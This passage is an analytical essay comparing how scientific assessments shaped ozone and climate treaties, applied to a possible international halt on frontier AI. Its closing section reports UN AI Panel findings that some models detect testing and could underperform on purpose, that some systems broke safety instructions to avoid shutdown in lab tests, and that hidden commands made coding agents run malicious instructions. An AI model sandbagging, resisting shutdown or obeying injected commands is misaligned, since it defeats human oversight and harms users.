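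Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. In 2019 researchers using measurements from South Korea and Japan traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen almost to their level before the rise. NOAA's *2022 News & Events* (2022) lists the "scientific investigations and policy responses" that followed the discovery among the highlights of the 2022 scientific assessment.

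This was a success for atmospheric measurement, but a slow one. The rise had gone on for about five years before anyone published it, and routine monitoring revealed it between two scientific assessments. Scientists could trace part of the increase to eastern China because stations happened to lie downwind. They could not trace the rest as precisely because much of the world has no suitable station nearby.

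The parties have been trying to fill these gaps. By July 2026 an expert committee had identified ten possible sites in five regions, and Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had expressed interest in hosting a station. Saudi Arabia and India insisted that stations must be voluntary and must not be used for enforcement. Iran asked whether a country would need its neighbours' consent for a station that could detect their emissions. In November, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties could not agree on how host countries would operate the stations and adopted no decision.

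HFC-23, mainly a by-product of making HCFC-22, presents a similar problem. The Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy it as far as practicable. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) reports that the two panels estimated the gap between the emissions they could account for and those implied by atmospheric measurements at 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes a year. Under the treaty, a tonne of HFC-23 counts as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the gap is equivalent to roughly 140 to 200 million tonnes a year.

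The panels found no new industry or source that could explain the gap. They noted that a market in credits for destroying HFC-23 ended in 2015, about when the gap widened, but called any connection speculative. The parties have requested work on HFC-23 at every annual meeting from 2023 to 2026, though in 2025 some delegates questioned whether asking for another report served any purpose. More analysis seems unlikely to settle the matter without measurements closer to the factories, and countries that might be responsible have little reason to ask for them.

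An AI halt protocol would depend even more on monitoring that states agree to in advance. CFC-11 eventually reaches instruments in other countries even if the producer does not cooperate, but training an AI model leaves no comparable trace in the air.

### Feedstocks: an exemption based on a low estimate

Factories use some ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, or raw materials, for other products. HCFC-22, for instance, is used to make the plastic in non-stick pans. The treaty excludes feedstocks from a country's calculated production, on the reasoning that factories convert them into something else and they never reach the air.

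Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace this exclusion to an assumption that only 0.5% of the feedstock produced would escape. They project that emissions will average 3.6% of production from 2024 to 2100 if nothing changes, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. Emissions at that rate could delay mid-latitude ozone recovery by 6 to 11 years.

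The length of the delay depends on how much feedstock industry will use decades from now, which nobody can predict well. The evidence that leakage exceeds the old assumption is stronger. Before this study, the 2022 scientific assessment had found that more feedstock chemicals were escaping than expected, as the International Ozone Commission notes.

Governments responded in 2024 with a decision on minimising feedstock emissions, but the decision set no binding limit. At the next annual meeting, a negotiating group "could not reach agreement", and the parties postponed further action. TEAP's chemicals committee told delegates in July 2026 that demand for two ingredients of fluorinated plastics was driving the recent growth in emissions, and promised new estimates in its next full report.

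The findings did not change the controls here because of the treaty's scope. Its definition of production excludes feedstocks, and changing that definition would probably take an amendment. Cost is another obstacle, since a strict limit could affect many products for which the feedstock has no obvious replacement. Better seals and equipment for destroying waste gases could cut leaks without ending feedstock use, but the treaty's main limits apply to production and consumption, and only its HFC-23 rule targets emissions directly.

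The drafters could have avoided part of this problem by making the exemption conditional on the 0.5% estimate. If an assessment later found that leakage was higher, feedstocks would automatically have come under the treaty, and the countries that wanted to keep the exemption would have had to win support for it.

### Nitrous oxide: an objection to the assessment itself

Nitrous oxide comes mainly from fertilised soil and manure, and also from some chemical plants. In the stratosphere, part of it turns into nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol has never limited nitrous oxide, although the 2022 scientific assessment estimated that human emissions of it in 2020 had more than twice the effect on ozone of that year's emissions of all CFCs.

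In July 2026 Lesotho asked the working group in Bangkok to consider nitrous oxide, calling it the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty, although some short-lived chlorine solvents are outside it too. Lesotho wanted the scientific and technology panels to assess the gas and did not propose a limit. Three days after raising the subject, it briefly presented its text and then withdrew it, saying the African Group needed to discuss the text further.

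According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Bahrain then argued that countries were already stretched by the HFC limits and that a new commitment could put their work on HFCs at risk. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Turkmenistan, Lebanon, Syria and Kuwait supported Bahrain. These countries also pointed out that many developing economies depend on farming, a major source of the gas, and they wanted other treaties to deal with the matter. Switzerland replied that industrial uses might fall within the protocol's scope. The European Union, the United Kingdom and South Africa joined Switzerland in welcoming future talks.

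The concern about farming is a serious reason to avoid strict limits on agriculture, since no country can phase out fertiliser as it phased out spray-can propellants. But an assessment could have separated farm emissions of nitrous oxide from those of chemical plants, which can destroy the gas with existing equipment. Russia went further and argued that nitrous oxide has no connection with atmospheric ozone, which contradicts decades of research. It also said that a European air pollution treaty already covered the gas, but that treaty's protocol on nitrogen oxides applies to nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide, not nitrous oxide.

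In this case the process stopped before the panels could begin work, because Lesotho lacked the agreement of its own regional group and a second group of countries opposed even asking the question. In 1990 governments had needed findings on both the science and the feasibility of cuts. The scientific panel can still write about nitrous oxide, because its instructions let it raise any relevant matter, but the technology panel is less likely to carry out a full study of feasible cuts unless the parties request one.

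### The 2026 assessment and the meeting in Kigali

The scientific panel's 2026 assessment updates the trends in ozone, ozone-depleting chemicals and HFCs. According to NOAA, it also covers the effects of stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by releasing reflective particles at high altitude. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that the previous assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stayed the same.

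The executive summary was due in September 2026. Adjustments require six months' notice, so the parties could not use the summary as the basis for adjusting any limit in November. The July working group's agenda contained no proposed adjustment or amendment.

The parties adopted 22 decisions in Kigali, and the Ozone Secretariat's account of the results mentions no tighter limit. They approved a new technology for destroying CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs, but could not agree on measures to improve licensing and combat illegal trade.

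The parties' largest decision was on funding, where they agreed to much less than their experts had estimated was needed. TEAP had estimated that developing countries would need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's earlier article *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed to $695 million, which is 41 to 57% of that estimate, and only $360 million of the $695 million is new money.

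The gap does not prove that governments ignored good advice. In July, Australia and the United States argued that the previous budget had far exceeded what countries needed, and the $335 million carried over from earlier funding supports that claim. Donors wanted TEAP to base its estimates on actual consumption instead of the maximum the treaty allows. TEAP acknowledged that it had been optimistic to assume that 19 developing countries would ratify the Kigali Amendment. Countries with small markets replied that training and administration cost almost the same however little refrigerant a country uses. If they are right, a budget based on past spending could leave some of them unable to meet their next targets.

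### How often did tighter controls follow?

The 2022 report was the panel's tenth scientific assessment. The table lists what the parties tightened after each one and before the next.

| Assessment | Tighter limits before the next assessment |
|---|---|
| 1989 | London, 1990 |
| 1991 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
| 1994 | Vienna, 1995, and Montreal, 1997 |
| 1998 | Beijing, 1999 |
| 2002 | None |
| 2006 | Montreal, 2007 |
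| 2010 | None |
| 2014 | Kigali, 2016, by amendment |
| 2018 | None |
| 2022 | None by the end of the 2026 meeting |

Tighter limits followed six of the ten assessments, or five if only adjustments count. They followed all of the first four but only two of the last six. Part of the decline is because the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the secretariat's count, and cannot tighten a limit that is already zero. But methyl bromide fumigation, feedstock leaks and nitrous oxide still damage ozone, so the parties still had sources to control.

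Six in ten probably overstates the influence of the assessments. The parties receive one about every four years, so almost any decision they make will come within four years of an assessment, whether or not the assessment influenced it. The HFC limits, for example, followed the 2014 assessment, but governments had been negotiating over them since 2009, and it was mainly the position of China and India that changed in between.

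Counting whole assessments also hides the findings within them that did not change the controls. The 1994 assessment counts as a success because the parties set a phase-out date for methyl bromide, although they left fumigation of traded goods unlimited. Histories of the protocol tend to trace decisions back to the science behind them, which leaves out every finding that no government turned into a proposal. The failures described here do not correct that bias, because they attracted enough attention to leave a record. To calculate a fair success rate, someone who did not know the outcomes would have to list every finding that pointed to a stricter limit, and then check what the parties did about each. That rate would almost certainly be lower than six in ten.

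## How IPCC reports reach climate decisions, and why the link is weaker

The climate treaties also depend on regular expert reviews. The text of the first treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, went further than the Montreal Protocol by obliging governments to review their commitments in light of the science and then "take appropriate action". But no climate treaty lets the other parties tighten a country's emission limit without its consent, and under the 2015 Paris Agreement each country sets its own target.

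### An expert panel outside the treaty

UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization set up the IPCC in 1988, four years before governments agreed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, so the panel is not a treaty body. Its 195 member governments decide its budget, its timetable and the outline of every report. The convention's parties are nearly the same governments, but they meet separately and can request a report from the panel but not require one. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, requires its parties to convene expert panels.

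The IPCC describes its work as policy-relevant but not prescriptive. *Q&A* (Keating 2026), an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief, quotes the panel's rule that reports should be "neutral with respect to policy". IPCC scientists can estimate how far emissions must fall to keep warming below 2°C, but they cannot recommend that limit or propose how countries should share the cuts. The Montreal Protocol's technical panel, TEAP, works under a similar rule, but governments ask it more specific questions, such as how soon industry could stop using a solvent.

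Each IPCC assessment takes several years and has three main volumes, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation, which means cutting emissions. A synthesis report follows. Every volume goes through the same stages:

1. Member governments approve the outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and scientists whom the governments have elected to the panel's bureau choose among them.
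3. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second.
4. Governments comment on the final draft of the summary for policymakers.
5. Government delegates approve the summary line by line in the presence of the lead authors, and accept the long chapters as a whole.

Delegates work by consensus, so a single government can hold up a sentence, though the authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed from the mitigation summary several figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Some delegates feared that other governments would use the groupings against them in the climate talks. The figures stayed in the underlying report, which few officials read. Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that it commits governments to the findings, because a delegation cannot easily disown a sentence it has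 accepted.

After a report is complete, the IPCC presents it to the convention's Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice. Despite the name, this body consists of government delegates, who meet twice a year and also decide by consensus. They draft conclusions and can recommend a decision to the annual Conference of the Parties (COP). The COP usually "welcomes" the report or "takes note" of it and invites governments to use it, but neither phrase changes any government's obligations.

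### A review clause that worked once

The 1992 convention gave industrial countries a loosely worded aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Article 4(2)(d) required the COP to review at its first session whether that aim was adequate, using the best available scientific information. The COP then had to take "appropriate action" based on the review, which could include amending the commitments. The parties had to hold a second review by the end of 1998 and more at regular intervals until they met the convention's objective.

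Under the Montreal Protocol, governments must assess the controls but only "may decide" to change them. The climate clause, by contrast, required a review followed by "appropriate action", although that phrase could mean almost anything.

The first review led to stronger commitments. In Berlin in April 1995, the parties concluded that the existing commitments were not adequate and agreed to negotiate stronger ones for industrial countries by 1997. This decision, the Berlin Mandate, ruled out new commitments for developing countries. It led to the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, in which industrial countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012.

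The IPCC finished its second assessment in December 1995, eight months after the Berlin conference, so delegates there relied on its earlier reports. The case for new commitments was not difficult to make, because the convention specified nothing after 2000 and the IPCC had calculated in 1990 that stabilising the carbon dioxide in the air would require an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60%. As with the ozone decisions of 1990, governments chose their direction before the latest assessment was finished. The second assessment, which found "a discernible human influence on global climate", probably mattered more in July 1996, when ministers endorsed it in Geneva and the United States first supported binding targets.

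The second review took place in Buenos Aires in November 1998. Most governments agreed that the commitments were inadequate, but they disagreed about why. The United States and several other industrial countries argued that no set of commitments could be adequate while developing countries had no limits. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 the year before against joining any agreement that exempted them. Developing countries replied that the real failure was that industrial countries had not kept their promises. They also feared that a bare finding of inadequacy would lead to negotiations on limits for them. When Argentina, the host, tried to put voluntary limits for developing countries on the agenda, other developing countries had the item removed.

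The meeting ended without a conclusion on the review. In 1999 developing countries asked to rename the agenda item so that it covered the "implementation" of the commitments. Other parties refused, and the item then returned to the COP's provisional agenda year after year and was always postponed without discussion.

The clause required governments to act if the commitments were inadequate but did not specify who would have to do more, so every government could accept the finding and still block the response. Scientific doubt played little part in this failure. By 1990 the ozone negotiators had largely settled who would do what, with a ten-year delay for developing countries and a fund to pay their extra costs.

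The climate parties also had no way to outvote a minority. At their 1995 meeting they failed to agree on a voting rule, partly because oil exporters opposed one, and they have worked by consensus ever since. This makes a duty to act hard to enforce, because only the parties as a body can fulfil it, and they need nearly everyone's consent to do so.

### How governments arrived at 1.5°C

Later reviews dealt with the global temperature goal instead of countries' commitments. In 2010 governments agreed to aim to limit warming to less than 2°C above pre-industrial levels. At the urging of small island states, they also agreed to review by 2015 whether the limit should be 1.5°C.

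For this review, governments held a "structured expert dialogue", in which delegates questioned scientists directly at four sessions between June 2013 and February 2015. Many of the scientists had written parts of the IPCC's fifth assessment, and here they could explain their findings without negotiating each sentence. The final report concluded that governments should treat 2°C as an upper limit to defend, not as a safe level of warming, and that less warming would be better, though the evidence on 1.5°C was thinner.

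Governments could not agree in the advisory body on what to conclude from this, so the question went to the Paris conference in December 2015. The Paris Agreement commits parties to hold warming "well below" 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Keating notes that some analysts credit the fifth assessment with informing this goal. That seems right for the risks between 1.5°C and 2°C, but the assessment contained few scenarios that kept warming to 1.5°C, and more than 100 vulnerable countries had campaigned for the lower figure. After adopting the goal, governments at the conference asked the IPCC for the main assessment of it, a report by 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and the emissions paths that would limit warming to that level.

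The IPCC's member governments approved that special report in South Korea in October 2018. Its scientists estimated that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Two months later, at the COP in Katowice, Poland, small island states proposed that the advisory body "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it, and the body reached no conclusion. The COP eventually adopted a sentence that welcomed the report's "timely completion" without mentioning its findings.

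All four governments belonged to the panel that had approved the summary line by line. The US delegation said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. This counts against the claim that line-by-line approval commits governments to the science, at least when accepting a finding might suggest that they should make larger cuts. The word "welcome" would have had no legal effect, but its opponents evidently thought other governments would cite it when asking them for stricter targets.

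### The stocktake and national targets

Under the Paris Agreement, each government must submit a new target, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. Each target is supposed to be stronger than the last, but the agreement does not set its size. Article 14 adds a global stocktake, a review every five years of collective progress towards the agreement's goals. Governments must take its outcome into account when they set their next targets.

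The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023. The IPCC describes the synthesis report of its sixth assessment as "direct scientific input" to the process, and the final decision included figures from the report. In that decision, governments recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019.

The next round of national targets fell far short of those figures. In November 2025 the UN climate secretariat calculated that the targets governments had announced would reduce emissions by about 12% by 2035. The stocktake is a review trigger, but each government responds to its result separately, so almost 200 governments can agree that the world needs a 60% cut without any of them being obliged to deliver a particular share of it.

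### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Since January 2024, governments have been arguing over whether the IPCC should finish the three main volumes of its seventh assessment in time for the second stocktake, which is due to end at COP33 in late 2028. The two schedules have long been mismatched, because an IPCC cycle lasts about seven years and a stocktake cycle five. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes three remedies the panel considered from 2017: a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with an update halfway, and special reports timed for each stocktake. A task group on the question ended in deadlock.

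In October 2026, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, governments narrowed the choice for the seventh assessment to four timetables:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Volumes ready for COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

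The stocktake's technical phase, in which experts and delegates examine the evidence, ends in June 2028. Under even the fastest options, only the physical science volume would be finished by then. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three volumes between February and April 2028, but the IPCC chair suggested in a paper that they could no longer be completed before June.

India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya want a slower schedule. According to Bomzan, India argued that scientists from developing countries need time to participate properly, and that the IPCC exists for more than monitoring one treaty process. Saudi Arabia objected to overlapping reviews and to a workplan driven by "the political priorities of a select group". Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting quotes an envoy from a Pacific island state who called the delay a "travesty" because island states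 need the science to save lives.

The concern about capacity has some basis, because the authors started work only after August 2025 and small delegations would have to review three long volumes at almost the same time. But a late report also suits governments that want less pressure to cut fossil fuels, including large oil exporters. The public arguments cannot show how much each motive matters, and the balance may differ between countries.

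The Addis Ababa talks ended without a timetable, as the five previous rounds had. In March, the timetable had not been on the provisional agenda. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that some members with few resources therefore stayed away and others had no mandate to negotiate. In April, the panel's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publishing by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. The friction also spread to the panel's discussion of the principles and procedures that govern its work, which the IPCC (2026) says it should review every five years.

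The dispute then spread to the budget, because the cost of each year's work depends on the schedule. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed talks explains that some countries opposed budget proposals that seemed to favour a particular timetable. Without an approved budget, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it already had. Governments met online in early December 2026 and agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise". A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries had been able to take part, after more than 30 had warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections.

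They put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea considers that too late for options 1 and 4, so the second stocktake will probably end without at least one of the three volumes.

A government that dislikes where an assessment may lead may be able to delay the report instead of disputing its findings. The Montreal Protocol limits this tactic by requiring a review at least every four years. A halt protocol that depended on an assessment would need a fixed reporting date and secure funding, or opponents could block the trigger by holding up the experts' budget.

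### The United States leaves

The United States has also begun to leave the climate institutions. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations depositary notice *United States of America* (2025). Three weeks earlier, President Donald Trump had ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the 1992 convention, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The withdrawal from the convention will take effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* notes that no other country has ever announced it would leave the convention, which the United States was the first industrial country to ratify.

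American scientists can still write for the IPCC, because observer organisations such as universities can nominate them. But the panel loses a government that had long been a major source of funding and expertise. The ozone treaties are not on the president's list, and US delegates were still arguing over the Montreal Protocol's budget in July 2026. One likely reason the US has stayed in these treaties is that American companies have already adapted to the ozone limits and sell the substitutes, so they would gain little from a US withdrawal and could lose markets.

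### The two regimes compared

| Step | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks the question | The parties to the treaty, who must hold a review at least every four years | The IPCC's member governments; the convention's parties can make requests |
| Who settles the summary | Scientists, for the scientific assessment | Government delegates and authors, line by line |
| Who assesses feasible cuts | Committees for each industrial use, with many members from industry | Chapter teams drawn mainly from universities and research institutes |
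| Who decides | The meeting of the parties, by consensus, with a vote available | The COP, by consensus, with no agreed voting rule; each government for its own target |
| What binds | Adjusted limits, on every party, normally six months after notice | The duty to submit and report on a target, but not its size |

Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015) stress in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* that the ozone experts' advice went to governments "unedited and uncensored for political convenience". Stephen Andersen helped lead the technology panel, so he is partly praising his own work. Delegates did soften the 1989 synthesis, but not the panel reports it drew on.

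The difference in legal force was greatest in the one period when climate law had numerical limits. In December 2012 governments agreed on a second round of Kyoto targets for 2013 to 2020. Because the targets were an amendment, three-quarters of the protocol's parties had to accept them before they could enter into force. That happened on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered. The ozone adjustments of the 1990s took about eight to ten months to enter into force.

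The same amendment introduced a procedure that it also called an adjustment. A country could propose a stricter target for itself, which would take effect without waiting for ratification unless more than three-quarters of the parties voting objected. The procedure did not change the targets of countries that were reluctant to volunteer.

### Was it the treaty design?

The Kyoto delay is good evidence that legal design affects speed. It is harder to establish that design also explains why ozone controls became so strict, since governments may have accepted a stronger procedure because they expected the problem to be cheap to solve.

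Article 4(2)(d) had much of what a review clause needs: a deadline, a scientific basis and a duty to act. It produced one decision and then stopped working, so a review clause alone cannot explain the Montreal Protocol's record. A review combined with adjustments that bind every party, the option of a vote and a fund might explain it, but the climate negotiators never tried that combination.

HFCs allow a closer comparison, because the gases do the same damage whichever treaty controls them. The Kyoto Protocol covered them from 1997 as one of several gases in a national total, so a government could meet its target by cutting other gases instead. The parties to the Montreal Protocol later gave HFCs their own schedule, which also set limits for developing countries. The ozone treaty's committees already knew the refrigeration industry, and its fund already paid for new equipment. The HFC case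 is evidence for the value of those institutions, but weaker evidence for the adjustment procedure, since adding HFCs took an amendment.

### Was it the quality of the mitigation reports?

Edward Parson, whose essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* explains TEAP's success, blames much of the climate deadlock on the IPCC's assessments of how to cut emissions. He admires the panel's work on atmospheric science but criticizes it for using the same method for mitigation, with large teams of academics writing about broad issues, lengthy reviews and a summary that governments negotiate. Hardly any industry experts took part. He thinks the results were too general to guide policy or help a company reduce its emissions.

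He proposed separate assessments for manageable parts of the problem, such as steel, vehicle fuel efficiency, household appliances and industrial gases. He left out gas turbines and solar cells, where a technical lead is worth so much that competitors would not share what they know. He also accepted that climate policy could not copy the ozone approach of eliminating the harmful activity.

Parson wrote in 2002, and the IPCC has since changed part of what he criticised. Its mitigation volume has had chapters on transport, buildings and industry since 2007. The 2022 volume estimated that measures costing $100 or less per tonne of carbon dioxide could halve global emissions from their 2019 level by 2030. Governments then had an estimate of feasible cuts by sector, but no binding limit followed. Parson could answer that a cost estimate from academics is much less persuasive than an engineer's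 statement that a factory can do without a chemical by a given date.

By Parson's own account, the 50% cut in CFCs had given companies a reason to help the ozone panel, but most companies in 2002 paid nothing to emit greenhouse gases. The vague mitigation reports may therefore have been a result of weak climate rules as well as a cause. Parson proposes starting small, on the theory that even a modest price on emissions would draw in the firms most affected, and that their innovations would then make stricter rules easier to pass.

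### Was it cheaper to save the ozone layer?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, and the economist Scott Barrett (2003), in *Environment and Statecraft*, give more weight to what each treaty would cost and whom it would benefit. Sunstein compares estimates for the United States that were available when it was deciding whether to join:

| Action | Benefits to the US, billions of dollars | Costs to the US, billions of dollars | Benefit per dollar |
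|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | $170 |
| The same ozone cuts by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | $0.04 |

By the figures in the middle row, the United States would have gained from giving up CFCs even if no other country had followed. It had no such reason to join Kyoto, because most of the benefit of an American cut in carbon dioxide goes to other countries, and developing countries' emissions, which Kyoto did not limit, would have kept growing.

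Sunstein's figures are shaky. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the ozone benefits by counting skin cancers avoided until 2165 and putting a high value on each life. The Kyoto figures come from a model by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that assumed modest climate damage. In 2023 the EPA valued the harm from one tonne of carbon dioxide at $190, many times what that model implied. Sunstein's argument is less affected than his numbers, because it depends on what American officials believed at the time.

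Substitutes made much of the difference. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* points out that DuPont, which had a quarter of the CFC market, identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. The company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the 1987 treaty. The essay also casts doubt on public alarm as an explanation. In a US poll taken a few months after governments signed the protocol, the ozone layer ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems.

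Regulation and the development of substitutes each made the other more likely, as the essay acknowledges. DuPont largely stopped its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when US limits looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as they became likely again. Costs therefore changed with regulation and did not decide the outcome on their own. Industry went far beyond the 1979 estimates once it faced a binding target. Barrett also gives treaty design an important role, because the ozone treaty's trade restrictions made it costly for countries to stay outside it. He argues that such a threat is credible only when the countries making it would gain from carrying it out.

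Methyl bromide supports the economic explanation. It came under the same treaty, panels and voting rules as CFCs, but growers had no single replacement that worked in every soil, and the parties granted exemptions for years. By contrast, the cost of solar power fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, and many countries built far more of it than their governments had planned, yet the parties to the climate treaty adopted no new binding limits on emissions. Affordable substitutes seem close to necessary for a strict control, but they do not produce one where governments have no procedure for binding each other.

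On these measures, a halt to frontier AI is closer to the climate case than to the ozone case. The companies affected have no substitute to sell, and a country that stopped alone would bear most of the burden while its rivals continued.

### The IPCC's influence on national law

The IPCC's effect extends beyond treaty limits. Governments have also based domestic laws on its findings, sometimes faster than parties to the Montreal Protocol have acted on their own panels' findings.

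The United Kingdom's Climate Change Act of 2008 set a target of cutting emissions to 80% below 1990 levels by 2050. Ministers could change that percentage only if developments in climate science, or in international law or policy, made it appropriate. They also needed advice from an expert committee and the approval of Parliament. In October 2018, a week after the IPCC released its report on 1.5°C, ministers asked the committee for advice. The following May, the committee recommended a target of net zero, which became law in June 2019. The law changed under nine months after the IPCC report, whereas the ozone parties usually needed 13 to 18 months after a full scientific assessment.

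The British rule closely resembles the Montreal Protocol's evidence precondition. As in the ozone case, cost mattered alongside the science. The committee estimated that net zero would cost no larger a share of the economy than Parliament had accepted for the 80% target in 2008. The distant deadline also made the decision easier, because later governments would bear most of the cost.

A Dutch court used an IPCC figure to set a binding limit on national emissions. According to the panel's 2007 assessment, industrial countries would need to cut emissions by 25 to 40% from 1990 levels by 2020 for a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The environmental group Urgenda sued the Dutch state for planning a smaller cut, and in December 2019 the Supreme Court ordered a cut of at least 25% by the end of 2020. The IPCC had not recommended that any country make this cut. The court held that the state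 had a duty to protect its residents' human rights, and treated the IPCC's range as evidence of what that duty required. The Netherlands narrowly complied, with help from a mild winter and the pandemic.

The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to the Paris Agreement in July 2025. It described 1.5°C as the parties' primary temperature goal and treated IPCC reports as the best available science. It also concluded that governments have limited freedom in setting their targets, which must be capable of contributing adequately to the goal. The advisory opinion was not binding, and the United States had already given notice that it was leaving the agreement.

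## International assessments of AI risk and the decisions they feed

Two international assessments of AI risk now appear about once a year, one from a UN panel and one that began with a summit in Britain. Like the IPCC, both inform governments without recommending policies. But the IPCC's findings are used in existing treaties, while no treaty limits frontier AI. An expert panel under European Union law can influence decisions more directly, by sending an alert about a particular model to a regulator with the power to restrict it.

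| | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Request from governments at a summit, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
| Authors | 40 experts | A chair and about 100 experts | Up to 60 experts |
| Access to evidence | Published research and whatever developers disclose | Published research and whatever developers disclose | The same, plus documents that the European Commission may demand for it |
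| Who settles the text | The panel's members | The chair and the writers, with advice from governments' nominees | The panel's members |
| Frequency | Once a year, with briefs on single topics | About once a year, with shorter updates | Whenever the panel suspects a serious risk |
| Decision it feeds | None directly; governments hear the report at an annual dialogue | None directly; editions appear before AI summits | Whether the Commission investigates or restricts a model |

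### The UN AI Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN AI Panel, by consensus in August 2025. The Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requests one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel reviews existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to demand information from companies. It can publish a brief on an urgent topic without asking permission. Its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the panel cannot call a meeting of governments.

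More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not specify what happens when a member has one. TEAP, the ozone treaty's technology panel, has much more detailed rules for handling such conflicts.

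The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. That makes the panel more like the ozone scientists, who settle their own summary, than the IPCC, where governments negotiate the summary line by line. Governments influence the panel mainly through the appointments, and the United States objected to those. An American official quoted by the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, criticised the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members and said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence from authoritarian regimes. The panel has no such authority, so the official was probably objecting to what might follow from its reports.

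The resolution also limits the panel to non-military uses of AI. The panel therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and treats malicious uses of chemistry and biology as outside its mandate where they concern the military. A halt protocol that relied on this panel would have no assessment of military models, which are among those governments would find hardest to give up.

### What the panel found about safeguards

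The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who co-chairs it with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told reporters that members had written the text in about a month and a half, according to a UN transcript. The ozone scientists' 2026 assessment took more than three years from the choice of topics to the full report. The AI panel's speed shows that a global body can report quickly on a fast-moving technology, at least if it relies on existing research.

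In a press release, the United Nations (2026) summed up the panel's main warning: current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) supports this with several findings:

- Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share.
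- Leading companies have begun to restrict models that exceed a risk threshold, but each sets its own threshold and nobody outside verifies the results.
- Some models can recognise when researchers are testing them, and could perform worse on purpose to hide a dangerous ability.
- Researchers have no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.
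- By hiding commands in documents or code, attackers made widely used coding agents run malicious instructions in up to 84% of attempts.
- More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to voluntary company commitments, but few measure whether they work.

The findings vary in strength. The 84% figure is the highest success rate recorded, not a typical one, and a laboratory test in which a system resists shutdown does not show how often systems would do so in ordinary use. The finding that companies control the evidence is better established, and it limits the rest of the report because the panel depends on the same company disclosures as everyone else.

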